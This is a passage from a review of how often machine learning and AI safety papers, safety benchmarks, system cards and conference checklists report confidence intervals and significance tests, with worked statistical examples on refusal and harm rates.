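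Shepperd and colleagues found that 262 of 2,456 results (11%) were inconsistent, and another 29% came with too little information to check. The inconsistent results came from 16 papers, one of which also had a statistical error. In total, 22 of the 49 papers (45%) had at least one demonstrable error. Some of the errors could be typing mistakes, and the study didn't establish whether any of them changed a paper's conclusions. The papers were a convenience sample from an earlier review, so the 45% rate shouldn't be applied to machine learning in general, but it is high enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a reported interval or test is correct.

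### Comparing the rates

The table's only count from 2026 comes from the audit of evolutionary computation papers by Da Ros and colleagues, described earlier. The much larger 2026 survey by Coakley and colleagues had no item on uncertainty.

| Survey | Papers | What counted | How they coded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajgar and colleagues | 194 from ICLR 2017 | The phrase "confidence interval" | Keyword search | 6% |
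| | | A term for hypothesis testing | Keyword search | 6% |
| Király and colleagues | 121 on supervised learning from NIPS 2017 | Confidence intervals for performance | Two readers per paper, a third for disagreements | 32% |
| | | A formal statistical comparison | Same | 3% |
| Marie and colleagues | 769 on machine translation, 2010–2020 | A significance test of at least one score difference | Manual reading | 65% in 2011, the highest year |
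| Shepperd and colleagues | 49 on defect prediction, 2000–2018 | Any significance test | Manual reading | 27% |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 introducing language model benchmarks, 2018–2024 | Uncertainty estimates or tests used to compare results | One expert per paper, two for 46 papers | 16% |
| Da Ros and colleagues | 168 on evolutionary computation | A statistical test | Manual reading | 49% |

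The two surveys of 2017 papers found very different shares reporting confidence intervals, 6% and 32%. The conferences they covered have much in common, so most of the gap probably comes from how each survey counted intervals. A human reader can count an interval that a paper never names, which a keyword search would miss. Authors who run a significance test usually have to name it, and the two surveys' figures for tests are close, at 6% and 3%.

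Differences between fields in how often papers use formal tests are more likely to be real. The readers in three surveys all looked for such tests, and they found them in 3% of NIPS papers, up to 65% of translation papers, and 49% of evolutionary computation papers. The papers come from different years, but small differences in how readers coded them seem unlikely to produce gaps this large.

The computation required may explain some of the variation in reporting. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer to use their computing budget to improve a model instead of retraining it to measure its variability, and that reviewers seem not to object. Translation researchers can run a bootstrap test on translations they already have. This takes almost no extra computation, partly because the test ignores variation between training runs.

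Better software might also help, and Király and colleagues call for accessible code libraries that compute intervals and tests. Machine translation suggests that this wouldn't be enough, because researchers largely stopped using the field's two standard tests even though free software for both already existed.

The benchmark survey is difficult to compare with the others. Its 16% is half the 32% that Király and colleagues found, but it covers a different type of paper, and its criterion can be read in two ways. An author who introduces a benchmark may also care less about which model performs best than an author who proposes a new method. These two figures therefore aren't evidence that reporting declined between 2017 and 2024, though it may have.

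Sampling error explains little of the disagreement, because Bajgar, Király, Marie, Bean and their colleagues all tried to include every paper that met their criteria. Király and colleagues do, however, treat NIPS as representative of high-quality machine learning research. If supervised learning papers at that one conference resembled a random sample of such research, the 95% interval for their 32% would be 25% to 41%. That assumption is doubtful.

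Király and colleagues also argue that practice has probably worsened over time. They compare their results with Demšar's earlier count of papers from the ICML conference between 1999 and 2003. Between 19% and 48% of those papers a year reported confidence intervals or related quantities, and the 32% in the later survey is within that range. The later survey found formal comparisons in 3% of papers. Demšar's figure was as high as 53% in one year, but it included informal methods of comparison, and only 4% to 16% of papers a year used t-tests. That is still above 3%, but the two surveys covered different conferences and used different criteria, so the comparison is weak evidence of a decline.

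The translation survey gives the best evidence of a trend, because the same team applied one criterion to eleven years of papers from the same group of conferences. It shows that significance testing declined after 2016. The data end in 2020, and the decline may be specific to machine translation, where copying scores from earlier papers made testing harder.

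## What is known about AI safety papers

Nobody seems to have published a large study, with two people coding each paper, of how many AI safety papers report uncertainty. The closest sources are a review of 210 safety benchmarks and a pilot study of ten alignment papers, both from 2026. The review doesn't count how many benchmarks report uncertainty intervals, and a paper can meet the pilot's uncertainty criterion just by discussing its limitations. The reporting rate for AI safety papers is therefore unknown, as is how it compares with the rate in the rest of machine learning.

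Other audits of AI research address related but different questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines tests of AI models in applied fields and proposes a standard for reporting which model version researchers used and how they drew out its abilities. It names a 2024 audit by the Center for AI Safety as the most similar in method. That audit compared claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them.

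### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It lists far more tests of social bias, toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) than of deception, so the list overlaps only partly with behavioral safety studies.

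The paper counts 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) as relying mainly or only on the share of outputs that fall into one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. Its benchmark-by-benchmark coding gives many entries only a partial mark for this, so the 79% apparently includes benchmarks that also use other kinds of score.

Yu and colleagues write that safety benchmarks typically report these shares as single numbers without confidence intervals. They also write that many benchmarks report a variance, for example a mean toxicity score with a standard deviation. Both statements can be true, but they give no count, so readers can't tell how many of the 210 benchmarks report any uncertainty.

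The review counted 198 benchmarks (94%) as acknowledging uncertainty, which required only that a paper identify some source of uncertainty or variation, such as randomness in a model's responses or disagreement between evaluators. Yu and colleagues note that most papers do this in a disclaimer. A paper could qualify by warning that results may vary between runs without estimating how much, so the 94% is not the share of benchmarks that report uncertainty estimates. Benchmark teams that go further mostly address the reliability of their labels, by having several raters vote or by measuring their agreement. Only some give intervals or worst-case bounds. StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, gives 95% confidence intervals.

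The coding is also less reliable than independent double coding would be. One author coded every benchmark and a second reviewed the answers, and a reviewer who has seen an answer is more likely to accept it than to reach it independently. The paper gives no kappa, and Yu and colleagues advise treating the counts as indicative trends.

AI safety papers often use yes/no measures, which makes missing confidence intervals easier to replace, because a reader can calculate one from the rate and the number of independent prompts. A reader can do the same for an average toxicity score only if the paper also gives the spread of the scores.

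Yu and colleagues also object to calling these shares probabilities of unsafe behavior, because they depend on the prompts in the benchmark. They prefer "observed rate". To estimate how often harmful responses would occur in real use, they combine the rate with data on how common each kind of request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The uncertainty in a refusal rate matters more after this step. In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm. An error of one percentage point either way would put the failure rate anywhere from 1.2% to 3.2%, and the calibrated frequency would vary by the same factor of almost three.

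The example also contains an arithmetic error. The refusal rate for violence and extremism is 80.6%, and such requests make up 0.79% of real use. Unrefused requests of this kind should therefore be about 0.15% of all requests (19.4% of 0.79%), but the paper prints 1.15%. An interval wouldn't have revealed the error, but readers can find it because the paper also prints the inputs.

### The checklist for benchmark designers

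The review includes a 37-item checklist with four items on uncertainty. Yu and colleagues tried it on AIR 2024, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse requests that government regulations or company policies treat as risky.

| What the checklist asks for | Effort | Does AIR 2024 have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, standard errors or worst-case bounds for the main results | Low | No |
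| Agreement between human raters or with an LLM judge | Medium | Yes |
| Variation across seeds, reworded prompts and versions of the judge | Medium | Partly |
| An explicit safety margin when applying the results to real use | Medium | No |

AIR 2024 reports a human check of its LLM judge, with a kappa of 0.86, but gives no intervals for its refusal rates, including one of 89%. Yu and colleagues rate reporting intervals as low effort, and the human check was more demanding, so effort is an unlikely reason for the omission here. One benchmark can't show why authors generally leave out intervals.

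The item on intervals is stricter than a search for any error bar because it applies to the main results. But it doesn't specify what the interval must cover, so an interval based on repeated answers to a single question would satisfy it.

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. Their LLM judge matched an expert exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the 95% interval for that agreement runs from about 59% to 88%. The results section gives means over three runs without intervals, including an estimate that one model's potential harm is about 14 times another's. The project's online repository has sensitivity analyses, but the paper doesn't indicate how uncertain the factor of 14 is.

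### Two small audits of alignment papers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter rules of evidence for the field and reports two small audits. The audits cover different papers and use very different criteria for uncertainty.

The pilot covers ten papers. Four are about training models on human preferences, three about safety evaluation or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), two about interpretability and one about robustness. Navaie coded all of them alone. Nine of the ten (90%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 98%) met the criterion for stating uncertainty or remaining risk. But a substantive limitations section was enough to meet it, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the ten papers reported intervals.

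The other audit covers eight influential papers, none more recent than 2023, chosen to represent different areas. One is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Each paper received a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles, and all eight papers scored 0 on uncertainty. A full score for uncertainty required a structured register of assumptions, unknowns and failure modes, a statement of the remaining risk, and calibration or sensitivity analyses where they apply.

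The criterion doesn't mention error bars, so that zero doesn't mean the papers lacked them. A second coder rescored three of the papers, giving 24 scores to compare, and agreed with the first coder on 83% of them. The weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79. Only three of the 24 scores concerned uncertainty, so the audit provides very little evidence of whether people can apply that criterion consistently.

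In most of the groups of papers covered by the surveys described earlier, only a minority reported confidence intervals or statistical tests, so even basic statistical reporting isn't routine. This also conflicts with an assumption behind the proposal. Navaie writes that mainstream machine learning papers routinely report confidence intervals or P values, and that their real weakness is ignoring deeper uncertainty, such as how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. They may well have that weakness too.

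Navaie considers the pilot's most informative result to be that none of the ten papers cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that do is 0% to 27.8%. This result concerns verification and should be kept separate from counts of uncertainty reporting, since a paper can have correct intervals without anyone having replicated it. The criterion is also hard for a new paper to meet, because other teams usually can't replicate a result until its authors release it.

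Navaie has a larger study in progress. The registered plan is to take a stratified random sample of at least 30 alignment papers and have two people code each one, one of them recruited from outside. This will be a clear improvement on the pilot, but it keeps the pilot's uncertainty criterion, so the study won't show how often papers report intervals unless Navaie adds a criterion. A rate based on 30 papers would also be imprecise.

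### What a missing interval can hide

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the previous one, but without a confidence interval, readers may not see how weak the evidence is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight test suites, meaning the chance that a study using each suite would detect a real difference of a given size. If the rate of harmful responses fell from 1% to 0.5%, power would range from 14.9% to 59.3%, with 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts). Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

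The calculation assumes a 1% harm rate for every suite, so the figures differ only because the suites have different numbers of prompts, and they don't rank the suites by quality. Kaur also points out that one suite tests whether models refuse safe requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so the comparison is artificial for those two.

Suppose a developer's old model gives five harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts and its new model gives three. The developer could truthfully announce a 40% reduction. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 0.4% to 2.2% for the old model and 0.2% to 1.7% for the new one, so the data are also compatible with no improvement or with the new model being worse.

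These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but many suites contain families of prompts built from the same template. A common approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

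An interval can also make a safety result more convincing. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur argues that this is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only about 0.5% of the time. It is weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, which would let a model pass them all 59% of the time. A developer who says only that testing found no harmful responses omits this information.

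### Examples from developers and one safety paper

AI developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one harm measure reported with the exact numbers of harmful results and tests. None of the nine disclosures gave enough information about how similar related responses were.

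Even exact counts can be ambiguous. In Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one test gives a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Kaur argues that the missing rate per response is the one that matters for release decisions, because users receive individual responses.

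The evidence on charts is more anecdotal and mostly concerns capabilities, such as skill at mathematics. Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes charts from several organizations. Google DeepMind gives the accuracy of a multi-agent mathematics system plus or minus a standard error. The research group Epoch AI labels its error bars as standard errors, but only in two views of an interactive chart. The error bars on METR's chart are clearly labeled, but Arawjo found them almost too faint to see. Arawjo happened to come across these charts, so they show how developers' labels can go wrong but not how often they do.

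*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which compares teams of AI agents with single agents, shows that fuller labeling is possible. For one of its case studies, a task about sepsis, an appendix explains that mean scores have 95% t-intervals, rates have 95% Wilson intervals, and the 10th percentile, a measure of poor performance, has a 95% bootstrap interval. The appendix also lists the excluded runs and gives the number of runs for each model and setup, about 30.

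The intervals describe variation between repeated runs of the sepsis task, so they don't cover how the teams would perform on other tasks. With 30 runs, the 10th percentile depends on roughly the three lowest scores, so its bootstrap interval may be unreliable. The researchers also exclude runs that timed out or failed. If those runs differ from the rest, excluding them could make a setup look safer or less safe than it is.

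### Comparing safety papers with machine learning in general

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier assessment of AI benchmarks in general, reached a similar conclusion to the safety review. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria and found that most don't report the statistical significance of their results. At least two authors independently reviewed each benchmark and agreed on a score, which is more careful than the coding in the safety review. They also checked official websites and code repositories, so a benchmark could earn credit for information missing from its paper. But they favored commonly used benchmarks instead of sampling at random, and they didn't focus on safety.

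This assessment, the safety review and the earlier survey of 445 language model benchmarks (16%) all suggest that most benchmark papers lack intervals or tests. The three used different criteria, and they aren't independent because some benchmarks probably appear in more than one of them. Still, Yu and colleagues looked at 210 safety benchmarks and called point estimates typical, so most safety benchmarks probably don't have intervals for their main results.

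There is hardly any evidence on how often safety papers report uncertainty when they don't introduce a benchmark. Interpretability, for example, is a large part of safety research at the main conferences, but only two of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot are about it, and the pilot didn't record intervals. There is also no data on whether safety researchers report uncertainty more or less often than other machine learning researchers.

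Safety papers could plausibly report uncertainty either more or less often than other AI papers. They often measure yes/no behavior, for which confidence intervals are very easy to calculate, and this could raise the reporting rate. But they also often measure rare behavior with small test sets, which can produce embarrassingly wide intervals and give authors a reason to leave them out.

The quickest way to find out how often safety benchmark papers report uncertainty would be to add a column to the published coding of the 210 benchmarks, recording whether each paper gives an interval or statistical test for its main result. If 34 papers did, the rate would be 16%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 22% for similar benchmarks. Comparing safety papers with other machine learning papers would take more work, because the same coders would have to apply the same criterion to both groups. They would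 need to read about 250 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 16% and 26%.

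## What conference checklists ask

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS must fill in a checklist, and one of its questions is whether the paper reports uncertainty. In 2021 the question was a single line about error bars. It now comes with nine points of guidance, which some researchers consider excessive. Other venues have shorter versions of the question, and much AI safety research appears in venues without one.

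### How the NeurIPS question grew

The question goes back to a checklist by Joelle Pineau, a machine learning researcher at McGill University. The early version she presented at NeurIPS in 2018, transcribed in *From a slide in a NeurIPS 2018 keynote by Joelle Pineau*, already included the sample size behind each figure and table.

Version 2.0 of *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) has authors give the exact number of training and evaluation runs, define the statistics they use, and describe results with "central tendency (e.g. mean) & variation (e.g. error bars)". It doesn't mention significance tests or how to calculate an error bar. Its notes recommend two answer fields for each question, one for yes, no or not applicable and one for a comment. The current NeurIPS form has the same layout.

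NeurIPS first made a reproducibility checklist part of submission in 2019, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), written by the 2021 program chairs. In March 2021 the chairs announced a broader checklist that also covered ethics and societal impact. It drew on the reproducibility checklist, among other sources, and sometimes repeated its wording. Its one question on uncertainty was "Did you report error bars", with variation across random seeds as the example. The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines have the same question and one line of advice, to answer yes if the paper has error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for its main experiments.

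In 2023 NeurIPS expanded the question to include other information about statistical significance. This changed little, because the 2022 advice already accepted significance tests. NeurIPS made a larger change in 2024, when it added instructions on formulas, assumptions and types of error bar that are still in the 2026 form. Both dates come from a history of the question by Ben Recht, a critic of the checklist whose objections are discussed below.

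The checklist's location has also changed. In 2021 it was at the end of the submitted PDF, and accepted papers could omit it from the final version. NeurIPS (2023) told authors to enter their answers on OpenReview, the submission website, and to keep the checklist out of the submitted PDF. By 2024 it was back in the manuscript, as *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* describes, and in 2026 it must also be in the published paper. An auditor who searches complete PDFs for keywords should therefore watch for the false matches described earlier, especially from 2024 on.

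### What earns a yes

Question 7 of the 2026 form is whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined or other appropriate information" about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments that support the main claims. A reviewer should therefore find the result behind each claim in the abstract and check that it has an interval or a test.

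The evidence can be in an appendix, but the NeurIPS handbook (2026) tells reviewers that they don't have to read supplementary material. A reviewer may never see an interval that appears only there, so it's safer to put it next to the claim.

The phrase "other appropriate information" allows other methods. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, on 49 datasets. They answered yes partly because they had fitted a Bayesian model and reported its highest density intervals, the narrowest ranges that contain a given share of the probability. That answer seems legitimate. In their justification, they also mention error bars from repeated splits of the data, but they refer readers only to "the appendix", although NeurIPS asks for the specific section.

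### What the error bars cover

Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture. Its examples are the split between training and test data, the model's starting values, the random drawing of some parameter, and the overall run. These mostly suit research that involves training a model. A behavioral safety study of a released model has other sources of variation, such as the test questions, the sampled responses and the LLM judge. A paper reporting such a study should state which of these its error bars capture, even though NeurIPS doesn't list them.

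A reviewer should look for a phrase such as "over 100 questions" or "over five training seeds" and check whether it fits the claim. If the claim is about a training method, error bars calculated only over questions aren't enough.

### How the authors calculated them

Authors should also explain how they calculated uncertainty, such as with a formula, a call to a software library, or a bootstrap. A reviewer can often repeat the simplest calculations. Suppose a paper reports a deception rate of 12% with a standard error of 1.5 points, from 100 questions with five responses each. The formula for a rate gives 1.5 points with a sample size of 500, so the authors probably treated all 500 responses as independent. If the model always behaved the same way on a given question, the extra responses would add no information, and the standard error would be 3.2 points.

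This check is possible only if the paper gives the sample size. None of the nine points under question 7 mentions the number of runs or test items. That is a strange omission from such detailed guidance, especially since Pineau's much shorter checklist requires the exact number of runs. A reviewer should ask for the sample size whenever it's missing.

NeurIPS says authors should also state their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. The assumption that results are independent is often more doubtful. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other four. Any two training sets share three quarters of their data, so the five scores aren't independent, and the usual standard error can be too small. Reviewers should compare the stated assumptions with the experiment's design and look for repeated questions,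 shared templates or overlapping data.

### Labels and impossible values

The paper should make clear whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. A reviewer should look for the exact term in the caption or the text.

NeurIPS allows one-sigma error bars, which extend one standard deviation or standard error to each side, as long as authors label them. It prefers a two-sigma bar to a claimed "96% CI" when authors haven't verified that the errors are normally distributed. This is sound, because the bar's actual coverage may depend on normality. Even with normal errors, two sigma covers about 95.4%, slightly less than 96%. For a rate, the Wilson interval is better than either bar. Reviewers should check that any stated percentage matches the method.

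Authors should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend beyond the possible range, such as those that imply a negative error rate. This happens easily when the measured behavior is rare. If a judge flags 2 of 100 responses, the textbook 95% interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. Cutting it off at zero removes the impossible values but leaves the upper end too low, since the Wilson interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%. If a bar stops exactly at 0% or 100%, reviewers should ask how the authors calculated the other end.

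Finally, authors should explain in the text how they calculated any error bars or plus-or-minus values, and refer to the figures or tables where these appear.

### When authors can answer no or N/A

In question 7 of the NeurIPS checklist, N/A means that the paper has no experiments. The general instructions also allow N/A when the relevant information is "Not Available", so an author who ran experiments but has no error bars might think N/A is acceptable. The specific definition should take priority, and that author should answer no.

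The NeurIPS checklist prefers an answer of yes but considers no "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, such as that error bars would take too much computation. That is a reasonable justification for not retraining a large model with several seeds, but not for omitting the sampling error of a deception rate, which researchers can calculate from the responses they already have.

Answering no generally isn't grounds for rejection. NeurIPS warns that reviewers won't look kindly on a no to some questions, including whether the paper contains enough detail to reproduce its main results, but it gives no such warning for question 7. If a paper leaves out the whole checklist, NeurIPS rejects it without review.

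An author who answers no to the question about error bars can still lose points for omitting them. Reviewers may use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, and under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines they also judge whether the claims are well supported. The guidelines have no separate criterion for error bars, so a reviewer might ignore their absence or might mark the paper down because a claimed safety improvement could be due to chance.

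### Recht's objection

Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the growth of these instructions in 2025. He had little objection to the 2021 question, since many machine learning methods are random and he thinks it's worth checking whether a result varies wildly between runs. He objected to the later additions, which he called a "weird obsession with statistics".

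Recht sees no reason for readers to care about the normal approximation behind error bars from ten runs of some code. In his view, statistical tests are mostly rules for granting approval. He understands why regulators require them for new drugs, but argues that nobody has explained why, or whether, they improve NeurIPS papers. He also points out that the field's most important recent ideas, such as attention mechanisms, came from researchers' intuition.

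Recht is particularly unconvinced that small test sets need error bars. One popular set, from the AIME mathematics competition, has 15 problems. He finds it interesting if a machine can solve even one of them, and he would rather look at the answers than calculate a standard error.

Recht also points out that NeurIPS wants authors to disclose normal approximations but doesn't require them to release code. He blames the influence of companies that keep their models private. In a follow-up post, *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he calls for few mandates, and the only one he supports is stronger norms about openness in code, data and models.

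### The case for asking about uncertainty

*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, a 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes an argument by another statistician, Weijie Su, that without sound statistical methods, the evaluation of language models could face a crisis like the replication crisis in social science. The worry is that researchers game the evaluations they present. Error bars wouldn't prevent all of this, but they would make it harder to present a lucky run as an improvement. Bajgar and colleagues found that two runs of the same network often differ by at least as much as a typical published improvement.

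People who value statistics can still dislike the NeurIPS checklist. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), from the same blog, calls it "ridiculously detailed", in both its statistical questions and its other ones. The post argues that checklists can be useful, depending on their contents, and that required steps should meet a higher standard than optional ones.

Recht's point about solving one problem is right for some claims. One clear transcript may be enough to show that a model can deceive. But researchers need to know how much the rate could vary to show that the model deceives in 12% of cases, or less often than its predecessor. This matters more when the test set is small. If a model solves 12 of 15 problems, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 55% to 93%, so another model that solves 10 could easily be just as good.

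Reading all 15 responses is a good idea and may reveal flawed prompts, but it doesn't show how the model would behave on other prompts.

The objection also doesn't justify dropping the labels. Recht accepts that authors should show whether a result is stable across runs, and readers can't judge this from an unlabeled error bar. The requests to name the source of variation and to distinguish a standard deviation from a standard error follow directly from the 2021 question, and authors can meet both in one sentence of a caption.

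His criticism is more convincing on the finer points. The advice about two sigma and 96% intervals is confusing, and authors could follow it without making their results easier to interpret. The reference to "statistical significance" is also unhelpful, because a study that estimates one rate may have no hypothesis to test. NeurIPS could replace several of the nine points with a request for the sample size, the source of variation and the type of interval.

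Two of Recht's comparisons are less fair. NeurIPS requires neither error bars nor code, since authors can answer no to both questions. It also states that reviewers can't reject a paper just for not including code, unless the code is central to the contribution. Recht also writes that the checklist has three times as many items as the original. The 2022 form had 18 questions under five headings and the 2026 form has 16 numbered questions, so the number has tripled only if each old heading counts as one item.

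His preferred mandate would also help with uncertainty, because readers could calculate the intervals themselves if researchers released every response and label. But if the researchers trained only one model, readers couldn't tell from the data how much results vary between training seeds. Each reader would also have to repeat a calculation that the authors could have done once.

The complaint that nobody has shown these rules to improve papers is fair, and the next section covers the evidence on that.

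### Checklists at other venues

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for major language-processing conferences, adapted much of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS one. Question C3 covers descriptive statistics, such as error bars, and whether each result is a maximum, an average or a single run. Authors must name the relevant section if they answer yes and explain why if they answer no. Answering no isn't grounds for rejection, but the organizers reject papers without review if authors systematically omit these details.

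This question suits behavioral safety studies better than the NeurIPS one does. One of its suggestions is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is designed for rates. If the responses are independent, the interval covers the true rate at least as often as stated. For 12 deceptive responses out of 100, it runs from about 6.4% to 20%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval, and calculating it requires no further runs. The form also asks for the number of test examples, because a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one.

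NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), an earlier form for language-processing papers, is closer to Pineau's. For results that involve multiple experiments, it asks for the exact number of runs and for summary statistics such as the mean, variance or error bars. ICML (2024) adapted its guidelines from the 2022 NeurIPS checklist. Authors check their own papers against these guidelines, and reviewers also consider them.

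| Venue and year | How authors use it | Number of runs | Variation | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Mandatory form | Not in question 7 | Yes | Counts toward a yes |
| ACL Rolling Review, updated 2024 | Mandatory form | Only whether a result is a single run, an average or a maximum | Yes | Not mentioned |
| NAACL, 2021 | Form completed on submission | Exact number | Yes | Not mentioned |
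| ICML, 2024 | Guidelines for checking the paper | Not in the NeurIPS list it adapted | Error bars, in that list | Counts toward a yes in that list |

None of these forms makes a significance test compulsory. A paper could therefore meet them with an interval alone.

The table omits some venues. AISTATS (2024), a conference on AI and statistics, also asks authors for a reproducibility checklist, and AAAI, ICLR and the journal TMLR have their own submission rules. Organizers revise these forms from year to year, so authors should check the current version before submitting.

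### Safety research outside the conferences

A conference checklist applies only to papers submitted to that conference. A research group that publishes a safety result only as a preprint or forum post doesn't have to complete one, and neither does a company that publishes a system card. This is a significant gap, though companies and independent researchers can adopt a checklist voluntarily.

Some preprints include the NeurIPS checklist, usually because the authors prepared the paper for the conference. A completed checklist doesn't show that the paper passed review, because the authors write the answers themselves and the paper may be under review, rejected or never submitted.

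A new peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment could eventually cover some of this research, but its founding plan contains no checklist and no rule about reporting uncertainty. Paid reviewers would write a guide to each accepted paper, describing its main contribution and specific caveats, and could use it to warn readers about a missing uncertainty interval. The editors also hope to use language models to flag errors that software can check, which might include inconsistent intervals.

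The journal will also concentrate on theoretical and conceptual work at first. It will accept experiments that inform this work, but one editor has said there are no plans yet to publish replications of empirical studies. Most behavioral safety studies would probably fall outside its initial focus, so their authors will have to look elsewhere for a reporting standard.

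## How authors answer, and whether checklists change reporting

Checklist answers are an easy source of data on uncertainty reporting, but they record only what authors claim about their own papers. The largest collections come from NeurIPS in 2019 and from language-processing conferences in 2020, 2021 and 2025. The evidence on whether checklists lead authors to report more is much weaker.

### NeurIPS answers from 2019

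In 2019, NeurIPS required authors to complete Pineau's checklist when they submitted a paper, and again for the final version if the conference accepted it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions. The team found this surprising because, for 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics.

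Papers without experiments can't explain most of the 36% of submissions that marked error bars as not applicable. For 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments. Even if the other 11% were all theory papers that marked error bars as not applicable, at least 25% of submissions described experiments and gave the same answer, which is more than a quarter of the papers with experiments. Under today's NeurIPS guidance, their authors should answer no. The comment field was optional in 2019, so many of them never had to give a reason.

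When NeurIPS asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission, 34% said yes. The rest include reviewers who hadn't read the checklist.

Pineau and colleagues had no data on whether the answers about error bars were true, but they did have a check on the answers about code. Authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The remaining claims weren't necessarily false, since some reviewers may have overlooked a link. But a link is much easier to check than an error bar, and it would be optimistic to assume that answers about error bars are more accurate.

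### Language-processing conferences

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They included rejected papers but left out those that authors withdrew or organizers rejected without review. Across all items, 62.7% of the answers were yes. Five of the 19 items received yes answers less than half the time, including the item on summary statistics, such as a mean, a variance or error bars.

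That result combines two different questions. At two of the conferences, authors could answer yes if they reported any summary statistic. The other two asked for more, such as the mean and variance of results as a function of how many settings the authors had tried. The share of yes answers differed by 27.3 percentage points between EMNLP 2020, which used the stricter question, and EMNLP 2021, which used the looser one. The change of wording probably explains most of the gap, so the pooled figure is a poor estimate of how many authors claimed to report uncertainty.

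Some authors tended to report running times and computing hardware but not summary statistics. This pattern fits the idea that authors skip these statistics because repeating an experiment costs too much. But it accounted for only about 9% of the variation in answers, and it can't show why authors left the statistics out.

Some authors clearly didn't read the questions. In 848 cases (8.2%), they gave the same answer to every item, and in 664 of these the answer was always yes. Papers with more yes answers generally had a higher acceptance rate, but papers with only yes answers fell 3 to 10 points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers judged the papers rather than the forms. Authors also can't use the acceptance data to learn whether adding error bars would help, because careful teams may both write better papers and report more.

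### The public checklists from 2025

The earlier checklists were private. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* announced that readers would see the checklists of accepted papers and warned that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted the answers from 3,214 of these checklists. They looked at 2,074 "no" answers in the main track that needed an explanation and classified 44.9% of the explanations as inadequate because they were empty or had at most about ten words.

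Word count is a crude test of an explanation's quality. "We ran each model once because of cost" has eight words and is a good explanation, while a long one can be evasive. The 213 empty explanations, about 10% of the total, are clearer failures. Explanations in the experiments section, which includes the item on error bars, were inadequate less often than those in other sections.

The checklist has general questions, such as whether the authors ran computational experiments, followed by detailed ones. Jinnath and Zhao found that authors answered no to a general question but yes to one of its follow-ups on 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%). (Their abstract gives 6%, but the paper's table and text support 15.5%.) Only 50 checklists (2.8%) had this contradiction in the section on experiments.

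Jinnath and Zhao show the distribution of answers to C3, the error-bar item, only in a chart. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because C3 also covers whether a result is a mean, a maximum or a single run. An author who reports a single run as such might answer yes without having any error bars. Jinnath and Zhao have released their data, so someone could read the explanations and separate these cases. *ConfReady* (2025) has another 1,975 sets of ACL answers that could be used in the same way.

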